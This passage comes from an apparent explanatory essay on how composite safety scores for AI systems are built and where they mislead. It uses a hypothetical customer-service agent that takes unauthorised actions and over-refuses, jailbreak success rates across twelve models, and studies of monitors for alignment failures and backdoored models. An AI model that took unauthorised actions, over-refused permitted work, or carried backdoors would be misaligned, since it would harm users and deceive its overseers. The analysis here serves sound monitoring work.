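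The 100 only means that Gemini-2.5-Pro had the best result in the pool on every measure. It still carried out 9.4% of the wrapped requests. The score of Llama-3.2-1B depends just as much on the other models, because Qwen2.5-0.5B sets the worst limit for the first three measures. Without Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B would set them itself:

| Measure | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Best of the twelve | Llama's sub-score among twelve | Llama's sub-score among eleven |
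|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapped requests carried out | 70.8% | 65.6% | 9.4% | 8 | 0 |
| Incoherent replies | 31.1% | 24.7% | 0.6% | 21 | 0 |
| Rise due to wrapping, in points | 59.0 | 49.6 | 7.6 | 18 | 0 |

A geometric mean is 0 if any of its inputs is 0, so the composite of Llama-3.2-1B would drop from about 20 to 0 even though none of its replies had changed. With fixed limits of 0% and 100%, its sub-score for wrapped requests would be 34.4 in either pool.

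The direction of a sub-score also needs checking. Phi-3.5-mini carried out 30.4% of the cybercrime requests and 27.3% of the weapons-related ones, while DeepSeek-V3 carried out 14.8% and 6.3%. Phi-3.5-mini was worse in both categories, but it gets the better sub-score for the difference between categories because its two rates are closer together.

In the appendix, Pal labels the composite "descriptive only" and says it is not a calibrated metric. Pal also notes that the best model gets 100 by construction, and that the first and third measures correlate at 0.996, so the success rate effectively counts twice. Anyone who quotes the ranking ought to quote these caveats too.

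### Standardisation

Standardisation measures how far a signal is from its average in units of its usual variation. The result is a z-score. With the sign chosen so that positive values are safer,

z = (mean − raw signal) / standard deviation

Suppose the agent's four signals averaged 6, 1, 4 and 8 over the past year, the same values as in week 1, with standard deviations of 2, 1, 1 and 2. The z-scores for week 2 are then +1 for harmful outputs, −3 for unauthorised actions, and +3 each for over-refusals and complaints. Their mean is +1, so the composite improves. If over-refusals and complaints had varied three times as much during the year, their z-scores would be +1 each and the mean would be 0, even though the agent's behaviour in week 2 would be the same.

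A z-score measures how unusual a value is, not how harmful, so it is useful mainly for detecting changes. For example, an agent that averages 50 unauthorised actions a week, with some variation, gets a z-score of 0 in any week with exactly 50.

Standardisation also works poorly for rare events. Paruolo and colleagues expect it to work less well when a distribution is very skewed or has long tails. If unauthorised actions occur at random with an average of one a week, about 2% of weeks will have four or more, which is at least three standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, values that high would occur only about 0.1% of the time. If the agent took no unauthorised actions during the year, the formula fails because it divides by a standard deviation of 0.

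### Distance from a healthy baseline

Engineers often want to know how far a machine is from its healthy state when all its sensors are considered together. The Mahalanobis distance does this and takes account of the way the signals normally move together. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a baseline period in which the system was healthy, and compute the mean and standard deviation of each signal.
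2. Convert the new observation into z-scores.
3. Compute the correlations between the signals in the baseline, and put them in a matrix R.
4. Compute the squared distance D² = zᵀR⁻¹z, where z is the list of z-scores and R⁻¹ is the inverse of R.
5. Compare D² with a threshold.

For two signals with correlation r, step 4 becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose over-refusals and complaints have a correlation of 0.8, because customers complain when the agent refuses them. In a week when both are two standard deviations above normal, the squared Mahalanobis distance, D², is (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36, or 4.4. If complaints are two standard deviations above normal while over-refusals are two below, D² is 40. Ordinary distance is the same in both weeks. The Mahalanobis distance correctly marks the second week as more unusual, since something other than refusals must be upsetting customers.

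*Intelligent Fault Diagnosis of Industrial Robot Based on Multiclass Mahalanobis-Taguchi System* follows nearly the same steps and also divides D² by the number of signals. *Detection of Wheel Polygonization Based on Wayside Monitoring and Artificial Intelligence* uses the distance as a damage index for train wheels, with a baseline from simulations. Medical researchers use the distance too. *Robust Physiological Metrics From Sparsely Sampled Networks* explains that ordinary distance counts redundant biomarkers twice, while the Mahalanobis distance gives them less weight.

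If the signals are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which provides a threshold. For two signals, D² exceeds 6.0 in 5% of healthy observations. *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025) uses a threshold of this kind to remove outliers from wind turbine data, whereas a safety monitor has to keep them.

The distance has a serious defect as a safety score because squaring removes whether a signal improved or worsened. If the four signals are uncorrelated, D² for week 2 is 1 + 9 + 9 + 9 = 28, far above the 5% threshold of 9.5 for four signals. Only 9 of the 28 come from the unauthorised actions, and the other 19 come from improvements. D² would be the same if complaints had risen from 8 to 14 instead of falling to 2.

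The same difficulty arises when the distance is computed from a model's activations. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* that a detector of this kind, unlike a safety classifier, checks whether a conversation resembles the training data rather than whether it is safe. They included harmless conversations translated into Swahili in their test because unfamiliar text can raise false alarms. When they combined a classifier with the Mahalanobis distance and a measure of how surprising the text is, the share of unforeseen failures caught rose from 39% to 45%. I think the distance should be used this way, as an extra alarm beside the score.

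The distance also needs a lot of baseline data. Four signals have 6 correlations, which can be estimated reasonably well from a year of weekly data, but twenty signals have 190. When signals are nearly redundant, small errors in R become large errors in its inverse. *Experimental Study on Damage Detection in Timber Specimens* had to modify the calculation for this reason.

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, faced this problem with up to 48 layers of a language model and 200 clean examples. They stabilised the matrix by shrinkage, which pulls the estimates towards a simpler pattern, and measured each example's distance from a baseline that excluded it. They intended the threshold to flag 10% of clean inputs, but in tests on models with hidden backdoors it flagged 12% to 16% on average. At that rate,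 10,000 harmless conversations would produce 1,200 to 1,600 false alarms.

### Logarithms for rare events

Some safety signals vary by factors of ten or a hundred, and a linear scale then hides most of the differences. Suppose the limits for serious incidents are 1 and 1,000 per million sessions. On a linear scale, a rise from 1 to 10 costs less than one point. Taking logarithms first gives

sub-score = 100 × (log worst limit − log raw signal) / (log worst limit − log best limit)

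Each tenfold increase now lowers the score by 33 points. This is sensible if the operator cares about proportional changes, but it means that a rise from 1 to 10 incidents lowers the score as much as a rise from 100 to 1,000, even though it adds only 9 incidents rather than 900.

The logarithm of 0 doesn't exist, so an operator with weeks free of incidents has to add a small constant to every count. Going from no incidents to one then counts as a threefold increase if the constant is 0.5, but about a hundredfold increase if it is 0.01. Logarithms also magnify chance variation in small counts, so they work best on rates from long periods.

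Percentages near 0 or 100 have a similar problem, which Pal handles with log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p) for a share p. Wrapping raised the success rate by 49.6 points for Llama-3.2-1B and 10.8 points for Qwen2.5-72B, but the log-odds increases were 2.30 and 2.06. Pal considers log-odds a better comparison because the difference in points mostly reflects where each model started. The composite uses the increases in points, and min-max scaling over the same twelve models puts these two 75 points apart on that measure. With log-odds, they would be only about 20 points apart.

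### Grades and traffic lights

Grades are easy to read, but they discard differences within a band and exaggerate small differences across its edge. The OECD handbook grades countries by their percentile on average years of schooling. Finland, with 10 years, and Sweden, with 11.4, both receive 60 points, while Canada, with 11.6, receives 80.

Averaging grades is a worse mistake. Suppose the operator shows a green light for sub-scores of 70 or more, amber from 40 to 69 and red below 40. With the original limits, week 1 has two green and two amber lights, and week 2 has three green and one red. To average them, the operator has to give the colours numbers:

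| Red, amber, green | Total, week 1 | Total, week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 8 | 9 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 10 | 9 |

All three numberings keep the colours in the right order, but one produces a tie, one an improvement and one a deterioration. The colours form an *ordinal scale*, which records order but not the size of the steps, so nothing in the data favours one numbering over another. Showing the four lights side by side would be better than any of these totals, because readers could see the red one.

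Counting how many signals improved avoids the numbering but has its own paradox. Welsch gives three pollutants the values 2, 6 and 3 in the first period, 4, 4 and 4 in the second, and 1, 5 and 5 in the third. Two of the three get worse from the first period to the second, and two get worse from the second to the third. But two of the three are better in the third period than in the first.

### Which averages survive a change of units

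Welsch calls an index *meaningful* if legitimate changes of units leave its verdict unchanged. The arithmetic mean can fail this test, as data for the Netherlands show. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons, so the mean fell from 258 to 255. Measuring phosphorus in units a tenth the size changes its values to 3,060 and 3,100, and the mean then rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls in both cases, because a change of units multiplies it by the same factor in both years.

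Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which combinations are safe for which signals. The answer depends on whether a signal has a true zero. Counts and masses do, and form a *ratio scale*. Temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit don't, and form an *interval scale*. These are the main results, as Welsch summarises them:

| Signals | Meaningful combination |
|---|---|
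| Ratio scales with separate units, such as masses of different pollutants | Weighted geometric mean, if all values are positive |
| Ratio scales with one common unit | Arithmetic mean, geometric mean and others |
| Interval scales with a common unit but separate zero points | Weighted arithmetic mean |
| Interval scales with separate units and zero points | None; the index can only follow a single signal |
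| Masses mixed with temperatures | None; the index can only follow a single signal |

Machine monitoring often combines temperatures with other readings, and dividing each reading by a reference value doesn't stop the choice of temperature unit from affecting the result. In an example from the OECD handbook, a composite of temperature and humidity divides each by the leading country's value. The composite rises slightly when the temperatures are in Celsius and falls slightly when they are in Fahrenheit.

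Fixed limits and min-max remove the units, because the limits change along with the signal, but the scale is still arbitrary. A sub-score with a best limit of 0 measures the signal in units of its worst limit, so moving that limit from 5 to 10 affects the average in the same way as a change of units. According to the table, an arithmetic mean of sub-scores is meaningful only if they share a unit, so that a point lost on complaints is as bad as a point lost on unauthorised actions. The operator has to establish this by judgement.

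The agent's raw counts have true zeros, so the geometric mean applies to them directly. It falls from 3.7 in week 1 to 2.4 in week 2, and no change of units can reverse that. I wouldn't take this as proof that the agent became safer. The geometric mean treats a fourfold rise in unauthorised actions as exactly cancelled by a fourfold fall in complaints, which is also a value judgement. A week without any unauthorised actions would bring the whole index to 0, the best possible result. The geometric mean doesn't fix Pal's composite either, because min-max scaling moves the zero point of every measure first.

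### Baselines that move

Z-scores, distances and percentile limits all need a reference period. Operators have good reason to update it as products change and new customers arrive, because an old baseline produces more and more false alarms. Feng and colleagues suggest adding harmless anomalies to the training data so that the detector stops flagging them.

A rolling baseline can hide slow deterioration, because the deterioration enters the baseline too. Suppose the agent's harmful outputs rise steadily from 6 to 12 a week over a year, with a standard deviation of 2. Against a fixed baseline of 6, the last week is three standard deviations worse than normal. Against the average of the previous eight weeks, it is only about a quarter of a standard deviation worse. The same is true of nearly every other week of the year, so the score would stay stable while harmful outputs doubled.

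On e-commerce data, *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) uses both a moving reference from the recent past and a fixed one from before the drift. Window length also matters. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), small windows are better at detecting sudden changes but may miss gradual ones.

*MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendation services, compares the current score every four hours with the average of the past 7 days and warns if it has dropped by 1.5 points. To catch slow declines, it also compares the 7-day average with a 30-day average and warns at a gap of 1 point. A sudden rise of 2 points raises an alert too, because in a stable system this is more likely to be a data problem than a real improvement.

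The 30-day baseline catches erosion that the 7-day one would miss, but it moves too. If a score falls steadily at 2 points a month, the 7-day average stays about 0.8 points below the 30-day average, which is never enough to trigger a warning, yet after three months the score is 6 points lower. Only a fixed reference can reveal this decline, so an operator who updates the baseline should keep the old one and report the score against both. Someone should also check that any recent week was healthy before it enters the new baseline.

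## Setting the weights

With equal weights, the composite score of the hypothetical customer-service agent rises from 67.5 to 70. Suppose the operator instead gives unauthorised actions a weight of w and divides the rest equally among harmful outputs, over-refusals and complaints. Between week 1 and week 2, those three sub-scores rise by 10, 30 and 30 points, or 23.3 on average, while the sub-score for unauthorised actions falls by 60. The composite then changes by

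change = 23.3 × (1 − w) − 60 × w

which is zero at w = 0.28. With a weight of 0.25 week 2 looks better, and with 0.30 it looks worse. Few people could say with confidence which of these two weights they prefer, so it matters where the weights come from.

### A weight is an exchange rate

In a weighted average, the ratio of two weights fixes how much one component must rise to offset a fall in the other, as Paruolo and colleagues point out. If unauthorised actions have a weight of 0.4 and complaints 0.2, two points gained on complaints make up for one point lost on unauthorised actions. People usually read weights more loosely, as measures of importance.

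In raw units the exchange rate also depends on the worst limits. With a best limit of 0, each unit of a raw signal lowers the composite by

weight × 100 / worst limit

With equal weights, one unauthorised action counted as much as 40 complaints, the rate given earlier. At w = 0.28, the other three signals each have a weight of 0.24, so the rate rises to 40 × 0.28 / 0.24, or about 47 complaints. The operator could get the same rate by keeping the weights equal and lowering the worst limit for unauthorised actions from 5 to about 4.3, which is why the verdict also changed at that limit.

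Weights and limits therefore both set the same quantity. An operator who sets a strict limit on unauthorised actions because they are serious, and then doubles their weight for the same reason, counts their seriousness twice.

### Equal weights and expert judgement

With equal weights, whoever draws up the list of signals decides how much each type of problem counts, even though the weights look neutral. Suppose the operator starts to record complaints by email and complaints by chat separately, and both sub-scores rise from 60 to 90. Each of the five signals now has a weight of 20%, so complaints count for 40% and unauthorised actions for 20%. The composite rises from 66 to 74, a gain of 8 points instead of 2.5, although the agent's behaviour is the same.

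A more deliberate method is budget allocation, in which each expert divides 100 points among the signals and the builder averages the results. Here is an invented panel of three:

| | Harmful outputs | Unauthorised actions | Over-refusals | Complaints | Change in composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of security | 30 | 50 | 10 | 10 | −21 |
| Head of customer support | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | +8 |
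| Product manager | 25 | 15 | 40 | 20 | +11.5 |
| **Average** | **25** | **28.3** | **23.3** | **23.3** | **−0.5** |

Week 2 comes out slightly worse under the average weights. If the head of security moved just five points from unauthorised actions to complaints, it would come out one point better. The average also hides a strong disagreement, so the operator should check the verdict under each person's weights before publishing a single verdict. Trying many random sets of weights is more thorough, as *Simulating the Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings With Random Measure Weights* does for American hospitals.

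Some people find it easier to compare signals two at a time. In the analytic hierarchy process, developed by Thomas Saaty, experts judge how many times more important one signal is than another. Suppose a panel rates unauthorised actions as twice as important as harmful outputs and four times as important as either over-refusals or complaints. It rates harmful outputs as three times as important as either over-refusals or complaints, and those two as equally important. These ratings are slightly inconsistent, because if unauthorised actions are twice as important as harmful outputs, they should be six times as important as over-refusals or complaints, not four. A common way to reconcile the ratings is to take the geometric mean of each signal's four ratios, including 1 for the comparison with itself, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. This gives weights of about 48% for unauthorised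 actions, 30% for harmful outputs and 11% each for over-refusals and complaints.

Comparing signals in pairs reveals contradictory judgments about their importance that dividing a fixed number of points among them would hide. But the number of questions grows quickly, from 6 for four signals to 66 for the twelve measures in Rath's drift index.

A weakness of both methods is that panel members judge importance, but the formula uses their answers as exchange rates between the measures. The panel can catch a mismatch by converting the weights back into raw units. With the weights from the pairwise comparison, one unauthorised action counts as much as about 177 complaints. If the panel finds that ratio absurd, the weights are wrong, however carefully its members made the comparisons.

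### Weights from correlations

Principal component analysis sets the weights without a panel. It uses the weights that make the weighted sum of the standardised signals vary most, subject to the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Signals that move together get large weights because their movements reinforce each other in the sum.

Weights set this way can be badly wrong for a safety score. Suppose that over the past year, over-refusals and complaints had a correlation of 0.8 and no other pair of signals was correlated. The first principal component then puts half the weight on over-refusals, half on complaints, and none on harmful outputs or unauthorised actions. Applying these weights to the sub-scores would raise the composite from 60 in week 1 to 90 in week 2.

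Country indices rarely take their weights from principal components analysis. Paruolo and colleagues explain that such weights are hard to interpret because they don't reflect how important each indicator is meant to be. The Product Market Regulation Index, which covers countries' rules on competition, once used principal components but later switched to a simpler, more transparent method.

### Weights fitted to failures

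Engineers can often set weights better because they know what eventually happened to the machines they measured. Liu, Gebraeel and Shi (2013), in *A Data-Level Fusion Model for Developing Composite Health Indices*, fitted the weights of a health index to records of simulated aircraft engines that ran until they failed. The simulations came from C-MAPSS, a NASA program that models wear in large commercial turbofans. Chehade (2017), in *Data-driven Approaches for Condition Monitoring and Predictive Analytics*, describes the method and compares it with two later ones. The data cover 100 training engines, with 20,631 observations from 21 sensors, and another 100 engines for testing.

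The procedure has four steps:

1. Keep only the sensors that show a consistent trend, meaning that the last reading before failure is higher than the first in every training engine, or lower in every one. Eleven of the 21 sensors pass.
2. Standardise their readings.
3. Write the health index as a weighted sum of the readings, with the weights unknown.
4. Choose the weights that best give the index two properties, a steady trend and a consistent value at failure.

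The first property is that an index of damage should only go up, because engine wear doesn't reverse between flights. If h(t) is the index at time t, the method adds up every decrease, max(h(t) − h(t+1), 0), over all times and engines, and minimizes the total.

The second property, a consistent index value at failure, makes a threshold possible. Suppose three engines fail with temperature readings of 8, 6 and 5 and vibration readings of 4, 6 and 7, in standardised units. The two readings sum to 12 each time, although each varies between engines, so an engineer could schedule maintenance before the sum reaches 12. The method therefore minimises the variance of the index at failure across engines.

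Chehade argues that an index should also travel a long way between a new engine and a failed one, because otherwise small errors in the index become large errors in the predicted failure time. This leads to a measure of signal quality:

signal quality = R² / (σ² + v)

R is the average distance that the index covers over an engine's life, σ² is the variance of its deviations from a smooth curve, and v is the index's variance at failure. The best single sensor, which measures static pressure at the compressor outlet, scores 32.8. Liu and colleagues' 2013 index scores 108.8, and Chehade's scores 143.4. Chehade chose the weights to maximise this ratio, so the lead over the 2013 index is weak evidence by itself. The results on the 100 test engines are better evidence. Chehade's index also predicted failure most accurately there, though only slightly more accurately than a method published between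 the two.

The right weights can depend on how a machine is running. *Multiple Sensor Data Fusion for Degradation Modeling and Prognostics* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2016) fits separate weights for each of six operating conditions, because an engine wears differently at different altitudes. *A Deep Learning Feature Fusion Based Health Index Construction Method for Prognostics* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues) goes further and replaces the weighted sum with a neural network.

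All of this work uses recorded failures to determine which weights are good, without anyone having to decide how important a pressure reading is. Operators of AI systems have no comparable failure records, so they have to choose weights by judgement and then find out what effect they have.

### Nominal and effective weights

A *nominal weight* is the one written in the formula. The *effective weight* of a signal is its actual influence on the composite, which also depends on how much the signal varies and how it correlates with the others. Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dean who rates professors by weighting publications, teaching and administration at one third each. They measure influence as the squared correlation between each component and the composite.

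In the first case, publications have a variance of 7, the other two have a variance of 1, and nothing is correlated. For uncorrelated components, the squared correlation is

weight² × variance / sum of all (weight² × variance)

The weights are equal, so they cancel and leave publications with a share of 7/9, or 0.778. Paruolo and colleagues print 0.016 for teaching and administration, which appears to be a slip. Their formula gives 1/9, or 0.111, for each, and the three shares add up to 1 only with that value. Publications are therefore seven times as influential as teaching, not 49 times as the printed figures imply.

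The dean can remove this imbalance by standardising the three components, but another appears if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7. The squared correlation with the overall score is then 0.227 for publications and 0.657 for each of the others. A professor who does mostly research could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications.

For general use, Paruolo and colleagues propose the *main effect*, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1905 as the correlation ratio:

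main effect = variance of the average composite at each value of the signal / variance of the composite

A signal's main effect is the share of the composite's variance that would disappear, on average, if the signal stayed fixed. The main effect equals the squared correlation when the relationship between the signal and the composite is linear, but it also captures curved relationships. The main effects of correlated signals can add up to more than 1. The covariance share is another measure, equal to the covariance between the weighted signal and the composite divided by the composite's variance. Covariance shares always add up to 1, but some can be negative.

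Both measures are easy to compute for the customer-service agent. Suppose that in the past year its sub-score for unauthorised actions had a standard deviation of 20 points, and the other three sub-scores had standard deviations of 10 points each. Suppose also that only the sub-scores for over-refusals and complaints were correlated, again at 0.8.

| Sub-score | Nominal weight | Covariance share | Main effect |
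|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 25% | 11.6% | 0.12 |
| Unauthorised actions | 25% | 46.5% | 0.47 |
| Over-refusals | 25% | 20.9% | 0.38 |
| Complaints | 25% | 20.9% | 0.38 |

Unauthorised actions have by far the largest effective weight, yet the composite rises in the week when they quadruple. Effective weights describe what moved the score over the whole year, while the result in any one week depends on the exchange rates.

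Adjusting the nominal weights until all four signals had the same influence would be a mistake here. The weight of unauthorised actions would have to drop to 19% because they vary so much, and the composite would rise by 5.1 points instead of 2.5 in week 2. Effective weights are a better guide when a score ranks many systems, since the ranking depends on how the systems differ.

### Why the stated importance is often out of reach

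Real rankings show large gaps between nominal and effective weights. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a nominal weight of 11% and life expectancy 33%, but Paruolo and colleagues found that their main effects were nearly equal, at 0.81 and 0.80. The index's four components were so strongly correlated that the weights were "little more than cosmetic". In the Times Higher Education Supplement's university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a nominal weight of 20%, but its main effect was only 9% of the sum of all the main effects.

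The gap between nominal weight and actual influence was largest in the Sustainable Society Index, where two components each had a weight of 2/7. Holding one of them constant would have removed about two thirds of the variance in the index, and holding the other constant less than a tenth, because some components were negatively correlated. Influence was much more even in the 2010 Human Development Index, where holding any one of the three equally weighted components constant would have removed between 84% and 90% of the variance.

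Builders can try to calculate the weights that would produce the influence they want. Paruolo and colleagues did this for five of the six indices, using squared correlations. In four of the five, some weights were negative, so no set of positive weights could produce the stated importance.

Suppose a composite contains only over-refusals and complaints, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.8. The operator wants over-refusals to have four times the influence of complaints, measured by squared correlation with the composite. Even with a weight of 0 on complaints, their squared correlation with the composite is 0.64, because the two signals are correlated. Reducing it to a quarter of the value for over-refusals requires weights of 2 on over-refusals and −1 on complaints. The composite would then fall whenever complaints improved and over-refusals stayed the same, which nobody would want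 from a safety score.

Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, propose to build this correction into the composite. Their weights are

weights = R⁻¹ × W

where R⁻¹ is the inverse of the correlation matrix, which the Mahalanobis distance also uses, and W lists the square roots of the intended variance shares. The builder then rescales the result. For the dean's second case, the formula gives 46% for publications and 27% each for teaching and administration, and all three components then have the same squared correlation with the composite, 0.46.

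Beauducel and Kock tested the idea on simulated data with five components, two of which were meant to have four times the influence of the others. An ordinary weighted sum produced this ratio when all the correlations were nearly the same, but not when they differed widely. The corrected composite produced it every time. However, for standardised components the formula is equivalent to the one that gave Paruolo and colleagues their negative weights, so it can also produce negative weights. A builder who uses it should check the signs of the weights first, and recompute them only at announced dates, since they change whenever the correlations do.

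### Safety signals that pull in opposite directions

Negative correlations are a practical problem for AI safety scores. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran eight safety benchmarks on 192 language models. Item response theory comes from educational testing and treats each prompt as an exam question:

probability of a safe response = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

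Here θ is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is the prompt's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. They then used the 134 models with complete scores to look for common factors behind the eight abilities.

A single factor explained 47% of the variance between models and fitted the correlations poorly, while three factors explained 77%: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01). Even with the best possible weights, a single safety score would therefore lose roughly half of the variance between these models.

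Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Two of the benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two have a correlation of 0.89. A third, OR-Bench-Hard, tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. Ability on it has correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on the other two.

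Suppose a builder standardises these three abilities and averages them with equal weights. With a correlation of −0.72 for both negative pairs, the results are:

| Benchmark | Nominal weight | Covariance share | Correlation with composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 33% | 62% | 0.85 |
| SORRY-Bench | 33% | 62% | 0.85 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 33% | −23% | −0.32 |

Answering harmless requests raises a model's score, yet the models that answer more of them tend to rank lower. Setting the weights by principal component analysis would be worse, because it would give OR-Bench-Hard a negative weight, so helpful answers would lower a model's score.

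Beauducel and Kock's formula gives all three benchmarks the same influence, with weights of about 25%, 25% and 49%. Averaging the two refusal benchmarks, then giving that average and the third benchmark half the weight each, produces nearly the same weights and is much easier to explain. But each benchmark then shares only 13% of its variance with the composite, so the score is a poor measure of both refusing harm and answering harmless requests. Paruolo and colleagues advise against aggregating components with important trade-offs, and these two seem a clear case. The correlations come from comparing different models, though, and a single agent can improve on both from one week to the next, as the agent in the example does.

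A model's score on a single benchmark also depends on weights. Safety benchmarks usually report a simple average, which treats all prompts as equally informative. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found that prompts vary widely in discrimination, meaning how sharply they distinguish safer models from less safe ones. An ability estimate gives more weight to prompts with high discrimination, so it can separate models whose averages are almost the same. On one benchmark, 67 of 77 models had averages above 0.95, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

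Prompts that distinguish between models are useful for ranking them, but how well a prompt does this has nothing to do with how severe a failure on it would be. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed every prompt on which all models got the same result, because such prompts contain no information about differences between models. A dangerous request that every model carried out would therefore have no effect on the scores.

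### How one measure came to dominate the hospital ratings

The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began its Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating in 2016, giving each hospital one to five stars. *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Request* (2019), a consultation document from YNHHSC/CORE, the Yale centre that helped develop the rating, explains how CMS set the weights at two levels. CMS sorted the measures into seven groups. After consulting experts, patient advocates and the public, it gave a weight of 22% each to mortality, readmission, safety of care and patient experience, and 4% each to three groups about how hospitals provide care.

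A latent variable model set the weights within each group. The model assumes that one hidden quality affects all the measures in a group, and estimates a *loading* for each measure, which determines how much it contributes to the group's score. Measures that correlate with the others or cover more patients get higher loadings.

One of the safety group's eight measures, PSI-90, is a composite of ten complications such as falls and blood clots. Its loading was above 0.90 in the published ratings, while none of the others exceeded 0.20. The other seven, including several for hospital infections, therefore contributed little to a group that made up 22% of the rating. Rush University Medical Center in Chicago calculated that a single measure accounted for about 98% of a hospital's safety score, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Hospital says CMS star rating system has been wrong for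 two years*. That measure was PSI-90 in the first four releases and complications after hip and knee replacements in the next version. Hospital Peer Review's *Medical Center Says CMS Star Ratings Miscalculated* reports that CMS disputed Rush's findings, but YNHHSC/CORE's own figures also show a large imbalance.

The loadings could also change abruptly. In 2018 CMS updated PSI-90 and other measures without changing the rating method, and the new safety scores correlated much less than usual with the previous ones. CMS withheld the ratings planned for July. One infection measure had a slightly negative loading, so in theory a hospital could lose points for doing well on it, although the effect was negligible.

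YNHHSC/CORE tried to fix the model by splitting the safety group into surgical and medical measures and replacing PSI-90 with its ten components. In the surgical group, the loading of hip and knee complications was 0.42 in July 2017, 0.98 in December 2017 and 0.43 in July 2018. With weights this unstable, a hospital cannot know how much an improvement will raise its score.

CMS (2020) replaced the latent variable model with a simple average of the measures in each group, and merged the three small groups into one. According to slides from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC, 2021), CMS dropped the model because it was hard to understand and its loadings were unpredictable.

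The simple average is also flawed, because it includes only the measures for which a hospital has a score. Each safety measure has a weight of one third at a hospital with three of them, but one eighth at a hospital with eight. The same rise in infections can therefore lower one hospital's score far more than another's.

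## Combining the sub-scores into one number

CMS changed how much each safety measure counts, but both of its methods add up weighted scores, so a hospital can offset a high infection rate by doing well on another measure. Statisticians call this *compensation*. The amount a composite allows depends on the formula that combines the sub-scores, and in the running example, changing only the formula can reverse the verdict.

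### Five formulas for the same two weeks

The hypothetical customer-service agent had sub-scores of 70, 80, 60 and 60 in week 1, and 80, 20, 90 and 90 in week 2. The 20 reflects four unauthorised actions. The table combines each week's sub-scores using five common formulas with equal weights. The last two formulas need a limit, which is set at 40, the earlier traffic-light limit below which a sub-score is red.

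| Formula | Week 1 | Week 2 | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 67.5 | 70 | Full |
| Geometric mean | 67.0 | 60.0 | Partial, and less for low sub-scores |
| Minimum | 60 | 20 | None |
| Number of sub-scores below 40 | 0 | 1 | None across the limit |
| Mean with a veto below 40 | 67.5 | Veto | Full above the limit, none below it |

With the arithmetic mean, a point gained on complaints always offsets a point lost on unauthorised actions, whether the sub-score for unauthorised actions is 90 or 10. With the geometric mean, here the fourth root of the product of the sub-scores, doubling one sub-score offsets halving another.

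From week 1 to week 2, the sub-score for unauthorised actions drops to a quarter of its value. The other three grow by factors of 1.14, 1.5 and 1.5, which multiply to 2.57, less than the factor of 4 needed to make up for the drop, so the geometric mean falls. Even with perfect scores of 100 on the other three signals, it would have reached only 66.9, just below its week 1 value. The geometric mean limits how far gains on some signals can offset a drop in another, but it would still have risen to 71.4 if the agent had taken three unauthorised actions instead of four, which is triple the number in week 1.

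The OECD handbook compares arithmetic and geometric means using two countries, one with the values 21, 1, 1 and 1 and the other with four 6s. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Adding one point to a low value raises the first country's geometric mean by 19%, while an extra point raises the second country's by only 4%. Under a geometric mean, a team therefore raises its score most by working on its weakest signal, which is a sensible incentive for safety work.

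As in Pal's ranking, a single sub-score of 0 brings the geometric mean to 0. A fifth unauthorised action in week 2 would therefore give the same composite as all four signals reaching their worst limits. Some builders avoid this by setting a minimum sub-score, but the composite then depends heavily on the minimum they choose. In this case, a minimum of 1 gives a composite of 28 and a minimum of 10 gives 50.

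The arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum all belong to one family:

generalised mean = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the power mean is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p becomes very negative it approaches the minimum. At p = −1, the harmonic mean, the agent's composite falls from 66.5 to 47.2. The verdict on week 2 changes from better to worse when p falls to just below 0.7. Few operators will have a strong opinion about whether p should be 0.6 or 0.8, so those who use the power mean should at least report the result for several values of p.

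The minimum allows no compensation, but it ignores most of the data. It would be 20 in week 2 even if the other three sub-scores had also dropped to 20. Counting breached limits also loses information, because a sub-score of 39 counts the same as a 0. The count also depends on which limit the operator uses. Under the agent's worst limits, neither week has a breach, since four unauthorised actions are fewer than five.

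With a veto, the composite is the mean of the sub-scores unless any of them is red. In a red week, the builder can cap the composite at 40 or show a warning instead of a number. The cap avoids a gap in the chart, but somebody will later average the 40 into a quarterly figure, where good weeks will offset it. The warning prevents this because it leaves no number to average.

### Interactions and rankings

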